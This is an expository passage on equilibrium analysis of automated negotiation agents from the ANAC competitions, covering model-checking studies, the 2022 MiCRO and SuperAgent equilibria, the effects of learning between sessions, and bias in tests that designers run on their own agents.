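With only two scenarios, we can't tell which of their many differences matters. For ANAC 2012, Williams used a more systematic set of 216 scenarios, made by combining each of 24 basic scenarios with three discount factors and three reservation values. For each discount factor, the analysis covered the agents that had scored best with it.

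| Discount factor | Equilibria among the top agents |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | All IAMhaggler2012, or all CUHKAgent |
| 0.75 | All AgentLG |
| 1.00 (no discounting) | Four AgentLG, four TheNegotiator Reloaded |

IAMhaggler2012 concedes faster when delay is expensive, which probably explains its success at 0.50. Williams designed that agent, but the comparison does not favor it throughout, since it finished fifth over all 216 scenarios. The list of agents also changes from row to row, so the table mixes the effect of discounting with the effect of the available rivals. Still, the table shows that a firm that loses money with every day of delay should not rely on an equilibrium from undiscounted scenarios.

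### Automating the search

A deviation graph with thousands of nodes is difficult to draw and read. *Improved EGT-based robustness analysis of negotiation strategies in multiagent systems* (Song, Hao and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and tests whether given properties hold. Engineers normally use such programs to find faults in software.

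A new competition among the finalists of 2010 to 2012 narrowed the field to the top six. Gahboninho, HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 had been 2011 finalists, and the other three were 2012 finalists. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, adjusts how long it presses an opponent for concessions. AgentLG concedes in three stages while it learns the opponent's preferences. OMACagent forecasts the opponent's future offers and sets its own pace accordingly.

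In the model checker, a state is a list of how many players use each agent. For every agent in use, a function calculates which alternative would earn its player the most. If switching to that alternative would earn more than staying, the model includes a transition to the resulting state. An artificial starting state has transitions to all the others, so the search covers them all.

The two kinds of stable set then correspond to standard problems in software verification. A pure equilibrium is a deadlock, a state with no way out. A best-reply cycle is a group of states that can all reach each other but have no transition out of the group. Model checkers usually stop at the first deadlock, so Song and colleagues modified theirs to find all of them. They also counted the states that could reach each stable set, which gives the size of its basin.

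Baarslag and colleagues had let only the player with the largest gain switch strategy. Song and colleagues objected that a player will not hold back just because somebody else has more to gain, so their model lets any player who can gain move next, though still only to its best alternative. They also didn't require a gain to be statistically significant. If every gain counts, the choice between the two rules for who moves affects the cycles and basins of attraction but not the pure equilibria.

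### Which of the six proved robust

Every game in the study had exactly one stable set, with a basin of 100 per cent:

| Players | Distinct profiles | Stable set | Agents in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | Cycle of 3 profiles | IAMhaggler2011, AgentLG, CUHKAgent |
| 6 | 462 | Group of 15 profiles | Gahboninho, IAMhaggler2011, AgentLG, CUHKAgent |
| 10 | 3,003 | Pure equilibrium | 3 Gahboninho, 7 AgentLG |
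| 20 | 53,130 | Pure equilibrium | 6 Gahboninho, 14 AgentLG |

The largest search took 84 seconds. In the six-player game, the stable set under the new rule is a group of 15 profiles. If only the player with the largest gain could move, it would be a cycle of four profiles, with the same four agents.

Song and colleagues then ranked the agents by elimination. They gave the agents in the stable set joint first place, then repeated the analysis without them. AgentLG came first or joint first with any number of players. IAMhaggler2011 was joint first with two or six players but last with ten or twenty, while Gahboninho rose from joint fifth to joint first. Song and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on the number of players.

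Much of that change comes from ignoring mixed equilibria. Their two-player payoffs have a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses Gahboninho about 30 per cent of the time and AgentLG about 70 per cent, the same proportions as in the pure equilibria with ten and twenty players. This equilibrium includes Gahboninho, which they ranked joint fifth for two players, but not CUHKAgent or IAMhaggler2011, which they ranked joint first. Solving the two-player table for mixed strategies would have given nearly the same answer for two players as for twenty.

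Both studies also assume that a player always finds its best switch. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) use sink equilibria, which drop this assumption. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles in which players can move from any profile to any other, but cannot leave the group, through switches that don't lower the switching player's own payoff. In the 2011 two-player game, a Gahboninho player facing Nice Tit-for-Tat gains most by switching to AgentK2, but would also gain 0.036 by switching to HardHeaded. HardHeaded therefore belongs to the game's sink equilibrium, although it is not in the best-reply cycle. Hakim and colleagues also calculate how likely play is to end in each sink from a given starting point, with larger gains making a switch more likely. These probabilities are more informative than a basin that only records which stable sets are reachable.

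### Where the two verdicts agree

HardHeaded does poorly in both studies for an agent that won a final. In the model-checking study, it ranks fifth or sixth and is in no stable set. In the 2011 data, it depends on having softer opponents. Gahboninho does well in both studies, at least with many players. The studies share three agents and probably some scenarios, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

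In the 2011 averages, IAMhaggler2011 appeared only in the small equilibrium with HardHeaded, but it was joint first in two of the four later games. It became attractive because it happened to do well against a new agent, AgentLG. Among the later six agents, it earns the most against AgentLG (0.595) and the least against CUHKAgent (0.470).

The outcome can also depend on how players switch strategies. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary game-theoretic perspective on agent-based complex negotiations*, placed 900 simulated players on a grid, with 100 using each of nine leading ANAC agents. Each player negotiated only with its six neighbours, then copied the most successful agent among them or kept its own if that had done best. After about 25 rounds, more than 96 per cent of the players were using Meta-Agent, which had finished sixth in the 2012 final. AgentLG and Gahboninho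 survived in small numbers, and CUHKAgent died out. This result does not contradict the equilibria, because the players copied successful neighbours rather than working out what a switch would earn. Meta-Agent was also not among the six agents in the model-checking study.

### Strategies nobody submitted

These conclusions hold only for one pool of entrants and the scenarios they played. That is enough for someone choosing from a public library of ANAC agents, but an equilibrium may no longer hold once the next year's entries are added.

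In the payoffs reported by Song and colleagues, this happened within a year. Among their three agents from 2011, it is an equilibrium for everybody to use Gahboninho, as in the original data, because Gahboninho earns more against itself (0.680) than HardHeaded (0.662) or IAMhaggler2011 (0.622) earns against it. But all three agents from 2012 earn more than that against Gahboninho: OMACagent earns 0.697, AgentLG 0.709 and CUHKAgent 0.740. Adding them raised the regret of the all-Gahboninho profile from zero to 0.059.

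An equilibrium can also fail against agents that already exist if the analysis leaves them out. Williams found that, among the top three agents of 2012, the only equilibrium was for everyone to use AgentLG. In the same data, AgentLG earns 0.618 against itself, while TheNegotiator Reloaded, which had tied for third place in the official final, earns 0.646 against AgentLG, so including it would have removed the equilibrium.

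Baarslag and colleagues considered generating new strategies automatically, but judged it too complex because someone would first have to describe the possible strategies with a set of parameters. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) did this with a configurable agent, and the resulting configuration beat every other agent in an ANAC-like tournament. Whether the new agent would upset an equilibrium among the old ones depends only on how well it does against the equilibrium agents, so a tournament win doesn't prove that it would.

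## The 2022 competition: the average winner and the equilibrium agent differ

ANAC 2022 produced far more data than ANAC 2011. In the Leiden University doctoral dissertation *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) estimated payoffs for all 19 entrants from 2,500 sessions per pair of agents. Under these payoffs, the agent with the best tournament score is not an equilibrium choice, but two other agents are. MiCRO, the one of those two with the higher payoff, came tenth in the tournament.

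### How the competition ran

The organisers, including Renting, wanted agents that learn from one session to the next. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2022* (2022), they promised every agent a directory where it could save and load any data. Agents also knew their opponent's name, so they could store data about each one. The same challenge had failed in 2021, when complicated rules about stored data discouraged participants and only two of eight entries learned between sessions. In 2022, 11 of the 19 entries did.

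A program generated the scenarios at random, with four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. A session lasted at most 60 seconds, and both sides got zero if they failed to agree. Each pair of agents negotiated 50 scenarios in a row. The organisers then erased the agents' files and ran the 50 sessions again with the two agents' utility functions swapped. They ran this procedure five times for the official competition (85,500 sessions) and 25 times for the later analysis (427,500 sessions).

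Neither included self-play, so Renting repeated the tournament with self-play to fill the diagonal of the payoff table. The game is symmetric because each agent in a pair took both roles equally often.

### A tie, then a clear winner

The official winner was DreamTeam109Agent, which ANAC (2022) lists first for individual utility. It scored 0.7247, and ChargingBoul came second with 0.7238. DreamTeam109Agent also won the prize for the highest combined utility of both sides. The two individual scores are statistically tied, since they differ by only 0.0009 and the standard errors in Renting's payoff table imply a standard error of about 0.004 for that difference with the official number of sessions.

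The paper *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) reports that one entrant, LuckyAgent2022, which had a bug, failed to reach a deal in most of its sessions. Its designers repaired it, and Renting used the repaired version in the larger rerun. The agent ChargingBoul came first in that rerun with 0.739, ahead of LuckyAgent2022 (0.724), DreamTeam109Agent (0.721) and SuperAgent (0.721). Its lead of 0.015 over second place is well outside the sampling error. MiCRO came tenth with 0.640, having placed ninth in the official results.

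ChargingBoul's first place is specific to that pool of opponents. Shymanski, its designer, reports that it came only tenth when the developers of another agent, ANOTO, tested it against a different set of opponents.

### MiCRO's rule

De Jonge introduced MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (2022). Before the session, the agent sorts all possible deals from best to worst for itself. On each turn, if it has offered no more distinct deals than its opponent has, it offers the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers, picked at random.

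MiCRO accepts an offer that is at least as good for itself as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It neither offers nor accepts anything below its reservation value. It doesn't estimate the opponent's preferences, doesn't learn and has no parameters to tune. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) points out that the strategy needs only a ranking of the deals, not their exact utilities.

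If both the café and the dealer use MiCRO and the café opens, the session goes like this:

| Turn | Offer | Café's utility | Dealer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | €800, this week | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dealer | €1,000, next month | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Café | €900, this week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dealer | €1,000, this week | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The café's agent would now have to offer its third-best deal, which is also €1,000 this week, so it accepts. If the dealer opens instead, the two agents need a couple more offers but reach the same deal.

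A dealer with a hardliner that only asks for €1,000 next month would gain nothing, because the café's agent would offer €800 this week, then €900 this week, and then repeat those two offers until the deadline. Conceding quickly doesn't help against MiCRO either, since MiCRO takes one small step down its list however large the opponent's concession was.

### Two pure equilibria

The payoff table has two pure equilibria. In one, both players choose MiCRO and earn 0.820 each; in the other, both choose SuperAgent and earn 0.767 each. SuperAgent divides a session into time slots, records how good the opponent's offers were in each, and in later sessions demands at least that much in the same slot. It becomes more willing to concede near the end, with some randomness so that opponents can't rely on this.

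| | SuperAgent | MiCRO |
|---|---|---|
| SuperAgent | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| MiCRO | 0.657 | 0.820 |

Of the other 18 agents, ChargingBoul does best against MiCRO, earning 0.764, so a player who leaves the MiCRO equilibrium loses at least 0.056. SuperAgent's margin is narrower, since DreamTeam109Agent earns 0.744 against it, only 0.023 less than SuperAgent earns against itself.

Renting tested both equilibria with one-sided Welch tests against all 18 alternatives. The largest p-value was 4 × 10⁻³⁴ for MiCRO and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for SuperAgent. To be cautious, Renting multiplied the p-values by 18, and SuperAgent's largest is still only about 0.011.

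Judging by their size, the published standard errors seem to have been calculated as if the 2,500 sessions were independent. But a learning agent carries what it has learned through 50 sessions in a row, so an odd start could affect the whole series. If the true standard errors were twice as large, the SuperAgent result would no longer pass the test, but the MiCRO result still would, because its margin is about 12 standard errors.

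De Jonge co-wrote the article based on this analysis and so has some stake in MiCRO's success. But Renting printed all 361 payoffs, and anyone can check the two equilibria by reading down two columns.

### The best mixed equilibrium

Using Gambit, Renting also found 21 mixed equilibria, all with lower payoffs than the two pure ones. The best of them follows from the four payoffs above. Let *s* be the probability that the opponent chooses SuperAgent rather than MiCRO. The two choices earn

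SuperAgent: 0.767*s* + 0.607(1 − *s*)

MiCRO: 0.657*s* + 0.820(1 − *s*)

These are equal when 0.110*s* = 0.213(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.213/0.323, or about 66 per cent. Both agents then earn 0.712. The players do worse than in either pure equilibrium because they often end up with one SuperAgent and one MiCRO, a poor combination for both.

ChargingBoul earns 0.684 × 0.66 + 0.764 × 0.34 = 0.711 against this equilibrium mixture, only about 0.001 less than the agents in the mixture earn. That gap is smaller than the sampling error, so a new set of sessions could easily produce a different equilibrium mixture that includes ChargingBoul.

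The 66 per cent is more useful as a threshold than as advice to randomise. A player who is sure the other side will use one of these two agents should choose MiCRO if the chance of meeting it is above 34 per cent. MiCRO has the higher payoff, and choosing it also requires less confidence that the other player will do the same.

With all 19 agents available, it is less obvious that players would end up at MiCRO. Suppose both players start with DreamTeam109Agent and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current agent. On the published payoffs, they go through SmartAgent, RGAgent, CompromisingAgent and ProcrastinAgent, and stop when both use SuperAgent. Across all 19 possible starting agents, this process ends at SuperAgent in 14 cases and at MiCRO in five.

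Even those five are fragile. Four of them depend on MiCRO being the best response to ChargingBoul, where it earns 0.822 to SuperAgent's 0.816, a difference of about one standard error. Renting prefers the MiCRO equilibrium because both players earn more in it. That is sensible if the players can reason their way to it together, but players who adapt step by step could well get stuck at SuperAgent.

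### How far the other agents are from equilibrium

Renting also tested the other 17 agents and concluded that none forms an equilibrium with itself. This result groups together agents that have little in common, so the table below adds each agent's regret when both players choose it, calculated from the published payoffs.

| Agent | Place in rerun | Payoff if both choose it | Best response to it | Regret |
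|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 0.809 | MiCRO (0.822) | 0.013 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 2 | 0.671 | DreamTeam109Agent (0.698) | 0.027 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 0.743 | SmartAgent (0.921) | 0.178 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 0.767 | Itself | 0 |
| RGAgent | 5 | 0.817 | CompromisingAgent (0.879) | 0.062 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 0.790 | ProcrastinAgent (0.981) | 0.191 |
| MiCRO | 10 | 0.820 | Itself | 0 |
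| Tjaronchery10Agent | 17 | 0.527 | RGAgent (0.573) | 0.046 |

If two firms both used ChargingBoul, each would earn 0.809, more than in the SuperAgent equilibrium. This is not quite an equilibrium, because one firm could gain up to 0.013 by switching to another program, but the cost of installing that program might well be larger.

It isn't even certain that ChargingBoul misses. The gap of 0.013 has a standard error of about 0.005, so the one-sided p-value is roughly 0.005. That is well below Renting's threshold of 0.05, but searching for any profitable deviation involves 18 tests, and correcting for them raises the p-value to about 0.08.

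The best response to DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner, is clearly SmartAgent, which came last in the rerun. DreamTeam109Agent accepts any offer when it estimates that the last round has come. For each opponent, it also tracks the share of possible deals it will accept, and raises this share after poor results. In the tournament, these habits prevented many failed sessions. Against SmartAgent it earns 0.445, slightly more than ChargingBoul's 0.427. But a player who knows that the other side uses DreamTeam109Agent can pick a stubborn agent and collect most of the value. SmartAgent, ProcrastinAgent and Tjaronchery10Agent all earn about 0.9 against it, although all three finished in the lower half.

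A low regret doesn't by itself show that an agent is good, though. Tjaronchery10Agent finished third from last, yet its regret is only 0.046. It refuses to concede in its first few sessions with an opponent, so every agent does badly against it, and a player facing it gains little by switching to another agent. Two players who both chose it would be fairly close to equilibrium but would earn 0.527 each, far less than with MiCRO, so it makes sense to report the payoff alongside the regret.

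### Why MiCRO came only tenth

Leaving out self-play doesn't explain the 2022 result, although it decided who won in 2011. MiCRO has the highest self-play payoff of all 19 agents, but with so many opponents, counting self-play would raise its score only from 0.640 to 0.649, and it would still be tenth.

Renting attributes the result to MiCRO doing well against competitive opponents but less well against weaker ones, which it either fails to exploit or fails to reach agreements with. In the payoffs, almost the whole gap between ChargingBoul in first place and MiCRO in tenth comes from the nine agents that finished below MiCRO. Against those nine, MiCRO averages 0.519 and ChargingBoul 0.716. Against the eight agents other than ChargingBoul that finished above MiCRO, MiCRO averages 0.753 and ChargingBoul 0.761.

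| Opponent | Share of its tournament sessions ending in a deal | MiCRO earns | ChargingBoul earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcrastinAgent | 66% | 0.104 | 0.490 |
| SmartAgent | 57% | 0.206 | 0.427 |
| BIUagent | 68% | 0.336 | 0.622 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 68% | 0.383 | 0.560 |
| PinarAgent | 72% | 0.497 | 0.725 |
| Agent4410 | 90% | 0.894 | 0.978 |
| AgentFish | 99.7% | 0.875 | 0.943 |

"Weaker" covers two kinds of agent here. Agent4410 and AgentFish are soft and reach a deal nearly every time. MiCRO does well against them, though ChargingBoul scores slightly higher. The top five agents in the table score badly but are not soft, and they fail to reach a deal in more than a quarter of their sessions. These five account for nearly three quarters of the gap between MiCRO and ChargingBoul.

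The likely reason is that MiCRO stops conceding when its opponent makes few new offers, and both sides earn zero if they reach no deal. ProcrastinAgent earns 0.085 against MiCRO and MiCRO earns 0.104, so they can rarely have reached a deal. ChargingBoul picks its offers at random from a range that widens over time, so many of them are probably new. MiCRO therefore keeps conceding, but it moves down its list of deals only one at a time. In those sessions MiCRO earns 0.822 and ChargingBoul 0.764.

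The equilibrium includes none of the five stubborn agents, because no player who expects to meet MiCRO would choose one. MiCRO is risky for a player who can't rely on opponents to avoid those agents. Against ProcrastinAgent, it earns 0.443 less than the best response, while ChargingBoul's shortfall is at most 0.216 against any of the 19 agents. ChargingBoul therefore looks like the safer choice for a firm that knows little about its counterparts' software.

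MiCRO can also do better against a different field of entrants. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues note that it came second of 15 in the 2023 competition. Each of the 19 agents from 2022 would have won some smaller tournaments among subsets of those agents.

### What learning contributed

The top four agents in the rerun all learn between sessions. The 11 learning agents averaged 0.666 and the other eight 0.623, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. SmartAgent came last even though it learns, and RGAgent came fifth without learning. Teams that made the effort to write a learning mechanism may also have written better agents in other respects.

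A better test compares the same agents with and without memory. Renting ran another tournament and emptied the agents' directories after every session, so they started each session without memory.

| Agent | Place with learning | Place without learning |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
| LearningAgent | 7 | 18 |
| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| MiCRO | 10 | 14 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

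DreamTeam109Agent and LearningAgent clearly ranked as high as they did because of learning. Part of their drop without it may be an artefact, as Renting acknowledges, because their designers had built them to rely on the missing memory. AgentFO2 and SmartAgent did worse with learning than without it. MiCRO doesn't use memory, so its place changed only because the other agents behaved differently.

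ChargingBoul came first either way. After each session, it splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the distinct offers in each. If the later half has more, it splits that half again, and so on. An opponent that passes this test five times has saved many of its new offers for the very end. In the next session, ChargingBoul times its own concessions to be just as late, and lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3 shortly before the deadline.

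ChargingBoul makes no such last-minute concession to an opponent it classifies as a hardliner. Shymanski explains that a failed session hurts the hardliner's tournament result more than ChargingBoul's. Refusing to concede is sensible for an entrant who cares about rank, but not for one who cares only about utility.

Learning also changes what a payoff means, because each payoff is an average over a series of 50 sessions that starts with no knowledge of the opponent. Choosing an agent here therefore means choosing it for the whole series. Renting ran the tournament for 1,000 rounds to see whether the scores settled. They changed noticeably during the first 400 rounds, and later changes were minor but still altered some rankings. AgentFO2 got steadily worse.

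A firm that negotiates with each supplier once a year would want payoffs from the first few sessions, while one that negotiates daily would want them from session 400 onwards. Renting published a full payoff table only for the 50-session series. Two players who both choose MiCRO would earn the same early or late in a series, apart from chance, but a learning agent could do better against MiCRO after a few hundred sessions than in the first 50.

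### Did the scenarios favour MiCRO?

De Jonge had introduced MiCRO to argue that the scenarios were probably too easy, since such a simple agent could beat some of the best entrants of earlier competitions. Many of the handmade scenarios from 2012 and 2013 had a kind of symmetry that led two MiCRO agents straight to a very good deal.

Renting measured this with a balance score, which is the highest total utility any deal gives the two sides minus the total from the deal two MiCRO agents would reach. In the café's negotiation, two MiCRO agents agree on €1,000 this week, for a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. No other deal has a higher total, so the score is zero, and the scenario counts as perfectly balanced even though the dealer gets more than the café.

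The randomly generated scenarios of 2022 were slightly less balanced than those of 2012 and 2013. The score was 0.05 or lower in 62 per cent of the 2022 scenarios, compared with 80 per cent of the earlier ones, and it was exactly zero in about a third of the 2022 scenarios. Renting could not explain why randomly generated scenarios are so often balanced.

To see whether this helped MiCRO, Renting split the scenarios into three groups of about the same size and recalculated the scores of all the agents in each:

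| Balance score | Average utility, all agents | Sessions ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.689 | 84% |
| Above 0, up to 0.05 | 0.652 | 82% |
| Above 0.05 | 0.611 | 79% |

All the agents did better in balanced scenarios, and the ranking hardly changed from group to group, with a few agents moving one or two places. So balance doesn't seem to have given MiCRO an advantage in the tournament.

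The degree of conflict made a bigger difference. Renting measured it as the distance between the most even of the efficient deals and a utility of 1 for both sides. The average utility was 0.814 in the scenarios with the least conflict and 0.471 in those with the most. DreamTeam109Agent came seventh in the low-conflict scenarios and first in the high-conflict ones, presumably because its readiness to concede helps most where deals are hard to reach.

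These comparisons concern tournament scores, and the equilibrium could be more sensitive to balance. By definition, two MiCRO agents that reach their deal in time together earn the highest possible total minus the balance score. In every scenario of the least balanced group, their average payoff is therefore more than 0.025 below the best possible average. The closest rival is only 0.056 behind in the averaged table. The rival's payoff against MiCRO probably falls in those scenarios too, so the equilibrium may well hold. Checking this would require a separate payoff table for each group but no new sessions.

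## Tests of a new strategy by its designers

The analyses of ANAC data used agents that other people had written and entered, but a researcher who introduces a new strategy has to choose which agents to include. Researchers usually add the new agent to a few well-known ones, often past winners, and simulate every combination. They then check whether any player would gain by switching to another agent when everyone uses the new one.

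This takes little computation and tests more than a tournament win does, because the new agent also has to do well against copies of itself. But a short list of agents makes the test easier to pass. If payoffs were random, each of *n* agents would be equally likely to have the highest payoff in a column, so a new agent would be the best response to itself with probability 1/*n*, which is one in three for three agents and one in 19 for the 2022 field. The designer also chooses the scenarios, the simulator's settings and the version of the new agent.

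### An agent that forecasts its opponent's concessions

Williams applied this design to IAMhaggler2012. Like IAMhaggler2011, the agent predicts the opponent's concessions to decide when to settle. It predicts them using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

A preliminary version of IAMhaggler2012 came seventh of eight in the 2012 final. Williams then ran 41,472 sessions among the finalists, using a revised version, and looked for equilibria among eight players. The players could usually choose only among the three agents with the best tournament scores in each group of scenarios. In the scenarios where delay reduced payoffs most, it was an equilibrium for all eight to use IAMhaggler2012. This was still an equilibrium when they could choose among the top four agents.

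IAMhaggler2012 also did well in the third of the scenarios where the two sides' interests were most opposed. These scenarios had two equilibria. In one, six players used IAMhaggler2012 and two used AgentLG, and 80 per cent of possible tournaments led to it. In the other, five used AgentLG and three used OMACagent. In the third of the scenarios with the least conflict, IAMhaggler2012 was not among the top three strategies. Williams suggests that it concedes enough to get a deal in difficult scenarios but too much in easy ones, because it ignores how its own behaviour affects an opponent that is also adapting.

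The analysis covered only the top three agents, so it included IAMhaggler2012 only where that agent had already scored well. IAMhaggler2012 came fifth over all 216 scenarios, so the overall equilibrium, in which everyone uses AgentLG, was calculated without it. The published payoffs are enough to analyse a two-player game with all eight finalists. This game has no pure equilibrium, but of the eight profiles in which both players use the same agent, the one with IAMhaggler2012 has the highest payoff (0.690 each) and the lowest regret (0.014). A player deviating from that profile does best by switching to TheNegotiator Reloaded, which earns 0.704.

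The same payoffs have a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses AgentLG 64 per cent of the time and TheNegotiator Reloaded 36 per cent. Both agents then earn 0.650, and IAMhaggler2012 would earn 0.644. The short list therefore left out a result fairly favourable to the designer's own agent.

Other choices probably favoured IAMhaggler2012. Williams divided the scenarios into three groups by each of four criteria (discounting, reservation value, conflict and size), which gave an agent twelve chances to appear in an equilibrium, and discussed the five groups with the more interesting results. The simulator also imposed a pause of at least 10 milliseconds between offers. Without it, some agents could make thousands of offers per second, whereas IAMhaggler2012 made between 14 and 49. The pause was reasonable, because the competition software had caused a similar delay in earlier years and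 agents on the internet have to wait for messages, but it narrowed the gap between IAMhaggler2012 and its faster rivals.

Designers can also tune an agent to the opponents it will face in the test. IAMhaggler2012 has a "spitefulness" setting, which makes it risk losing a deal to hold down the opponent's result. Williams chose the value on a separate set of scenarios, but against the same 2012 agents used in the main experiments. The best value was zero. In a tournament of eight agents, spite affects all of an agent's own sessions but only one in seven of each rival's, so it lowers the spiteful agent's overall result more than any rival's.

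Tuning mattered far more for IAMcrazyHaggler2012, a simple companion agent that never goes below a fixed utility. In self-play, it averaged 0.645 with a threshold of 0.7 and 0.249 with a threshold of 0.9. Two copies could agree in 19 of the 24 basic scenarios at the lower threshold, but in only two at the higher one. A designer who could choose the threshold after seeing the results would therefore have considerable influence over how well the agent appeared to perform.

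### What de Jonge proved about MiCRO

MiCRO has no parameters to tune and makes a new offer only when the opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* reports experiments in which MiCRO outperformed the strongest participants of ANAC 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019.

These were still the designer's own tests, but before the next competition, de Jonge (2022) predicted in *MiCRO Agent 2022* that the year's entry would be hard to exploit but unable to exploit weaker opponents. The 2022 data fit both parts of that prediction, since MiCRO came only tenth in the rerun but formed the better of the two pure equilibria.

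According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, de Jonge proved in 2024 that MiCRO is optimal among strategies the proof calls "consistent", under conditions that ANAC scenarios typically meet. The theorem therefore covers only certain scenarios and certain opponent strategies.

The restriction on strategies matters even in the café's negotiation. Two MiCRO agents would agree on €1,000 with delivery this week, which is worth 0.6 to the café. Now suppose the dealer keeps MiCRO and the café uses an agent written to exploit it:

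| Turn | Offer | Café's utility | Dealer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | €800, this week | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Dealer | €1,000, next month | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Café | €800, next month | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dealer | €1,000, this week | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Café | €900, this week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dealer | €900, next month | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Café | €900, this week | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Each side has now made three different offers, so the dealer's agent is ready to move to the fourth deal on its list. That deal is €900 this week, so the agent accepts, and the café earns 0.8 instead of 0.6. The café's second offer was a decoy, worth less to the dealer than no deal. The agent still conceded in return because MiCRO counts distinct offers regardless of their value.

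The tactic carries some risk, because the café doesn't know the dealer's preferences and would get only 0.4 if the dealer accepted the decoy. It also requires the café to reject a deal worth 0.6 after proposing one worth 0.4, which the word "consistent" presumably rules out. So MiCRO can be optimal within the class that the theorem covers, and stable among the 19 agents of 2022, while an agent written for the purpose could still gain by deviating.

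De Jonge took MiCRO's wins as evidence that the ANAC scenarios were too easy. The losing agents might just have had poor opponent models, but either way a designer can't assume that a complicated agent succeeds because of its complexity. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone testing a new strategy on ANAC-style scenarios at least compare it with MiCRO. They describe MiCRO as a tool for judging scenarios and other agents, and say its inventors don't intend it for practical use.

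### Extending MiCRO to three parties

ANAC used three-party negotiations from 2015 to 2018. The agents take turns either accepting the latest offer or replacing it with another, and a deal requires all three to accept. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues adapted MiCRO to this setting, where its rule of making as many offers as the opponent has no obvious meaning because there are two opponents.

Let *m* be the number of distinct deals the agent has offered, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers its two opponents have offered. They considered three conditions for making a new offer:

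- MiCRO-Max: *m* ≤ max(*n*₁, *n*₂)
- MiCRO-Mean: *m* ≤ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/2
- MiCRO-Min: *m* ≤ min(*n*₁, *n*₂)

Suppose two cafés want to share an espresso machine and the dealer hardly concedes. If both cafés use MiCRO-Max, each answers the other's new offers with new offers, and they may keep conceding until they propose the deal the dealer wanted from the start. MiCRO-Mean has a similar weakness when one of the other parties concedes quickly. If one opponent has made 99 distinct offers and the other only one, the mean is 50, so the agent makes up to 51 offers, whereas MiCRO-Min would stop at two.

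Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues chose the min rule because it keeps the original principle of never conceding more than an opponent. They did not test the other two versions, which they accept might perform well in practice.

The min rule alone can leave the agents stuck. Suppose all three parties use it, the first café and the dealer have each made three distinct offers, and the second café has made two:

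1. The first café has to wait for the second, so it repeats an earlier offer.
2. The second café is ready to concede. But it likes the offer on the table better than the one it was about to make, so it accepts and makes no new offer.
3. The dealer rejects that offer. It also has to wait for the second café, so it repeats an earlier offer too.

The second café's count is still two, and the same thing can happen in every later round. The solution is to count each deal an agent accepts as one it proposed. The second café's count then rises to three, and the others can make new offers again. Two-party MiCRO doesn't need this rule, because an acceptance ends the session.

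### Four agents in ten scenarios

The comparison agents were Atlas3, PonPoko and AgreeableAgent2018, the winners of ANAC 2015, 2017 and 2018. The 2016 winner could not run in the simulator. The new agent and these three can form 20 groups of three, including groups with two or three copies of the same agent. Each group negotiated in ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, with its members assigned to the three utility functions in all six possible ways. One run of this schedule therefore has 60 sessions per group and 1,200 in total. The published agreement rates are consistent with five runs, or 300 sessions per group, but not with one.

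| Agent | Mean utility | Mean utility when a deal is reached | Sessions ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO is tougher than AgreeableAgent and Atlas3, and gets more from the deals it makes. Its lead over AgreeableAgent is only about twice the standard error, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues say it may not be significant.

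These means include self-play, and a session between three copies of a strategy counts three times because each copy adds a result. Without sessions that include copies, as in a normal competition, the means would be 0.856 for MiCRO, 0.843 for PonPoko, 0.794 for AgreeableAgent and 0.703 for Atlas3. MiCRO would stay first, and PonPoko would move up to second.

For the equilibrium analysis, Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues fixed two players' choices of agent and compared what each agent would earn for the third. The last column below, calculated from their payoffs, shows how much more the best response earns than the second-best.

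| Other two players | Best response | Second best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO, MiCRO | MiCRO (0.8369) | Atlas3 (0.7591) | 0.0778 |
| MiCRO, AgreeableAgent | MiCRO (0.8068) | PonPoko (0.8059) | 0.0009 |
| MiCRO, PonPoko | AgreeableAgent (0.7005) | PonPoko (0.6927) | 0.0078 |
| MiCRO, Atlas3 | AgreeableAgent (0.8693) | MiCRO (0.8692) | 0.0001 |
| AgreeableAgent, AgreeableAgent | PonPoko (0.9181) | MiCRO (0.8605) | 0.0576 |
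| AgreeableAgent, PonPoko | MiCRO (0.8387) | PonPoko (0.8195) | 0.0192 |
| AgreeableAgent, Atlas3 | PonPoko (0.9183) | MiCRO (0.8912) | 0.0271 |
| PonPoko, PonPoko | PonPoko (0.7460) | MiCRO (0.7435) | 0.0025 |
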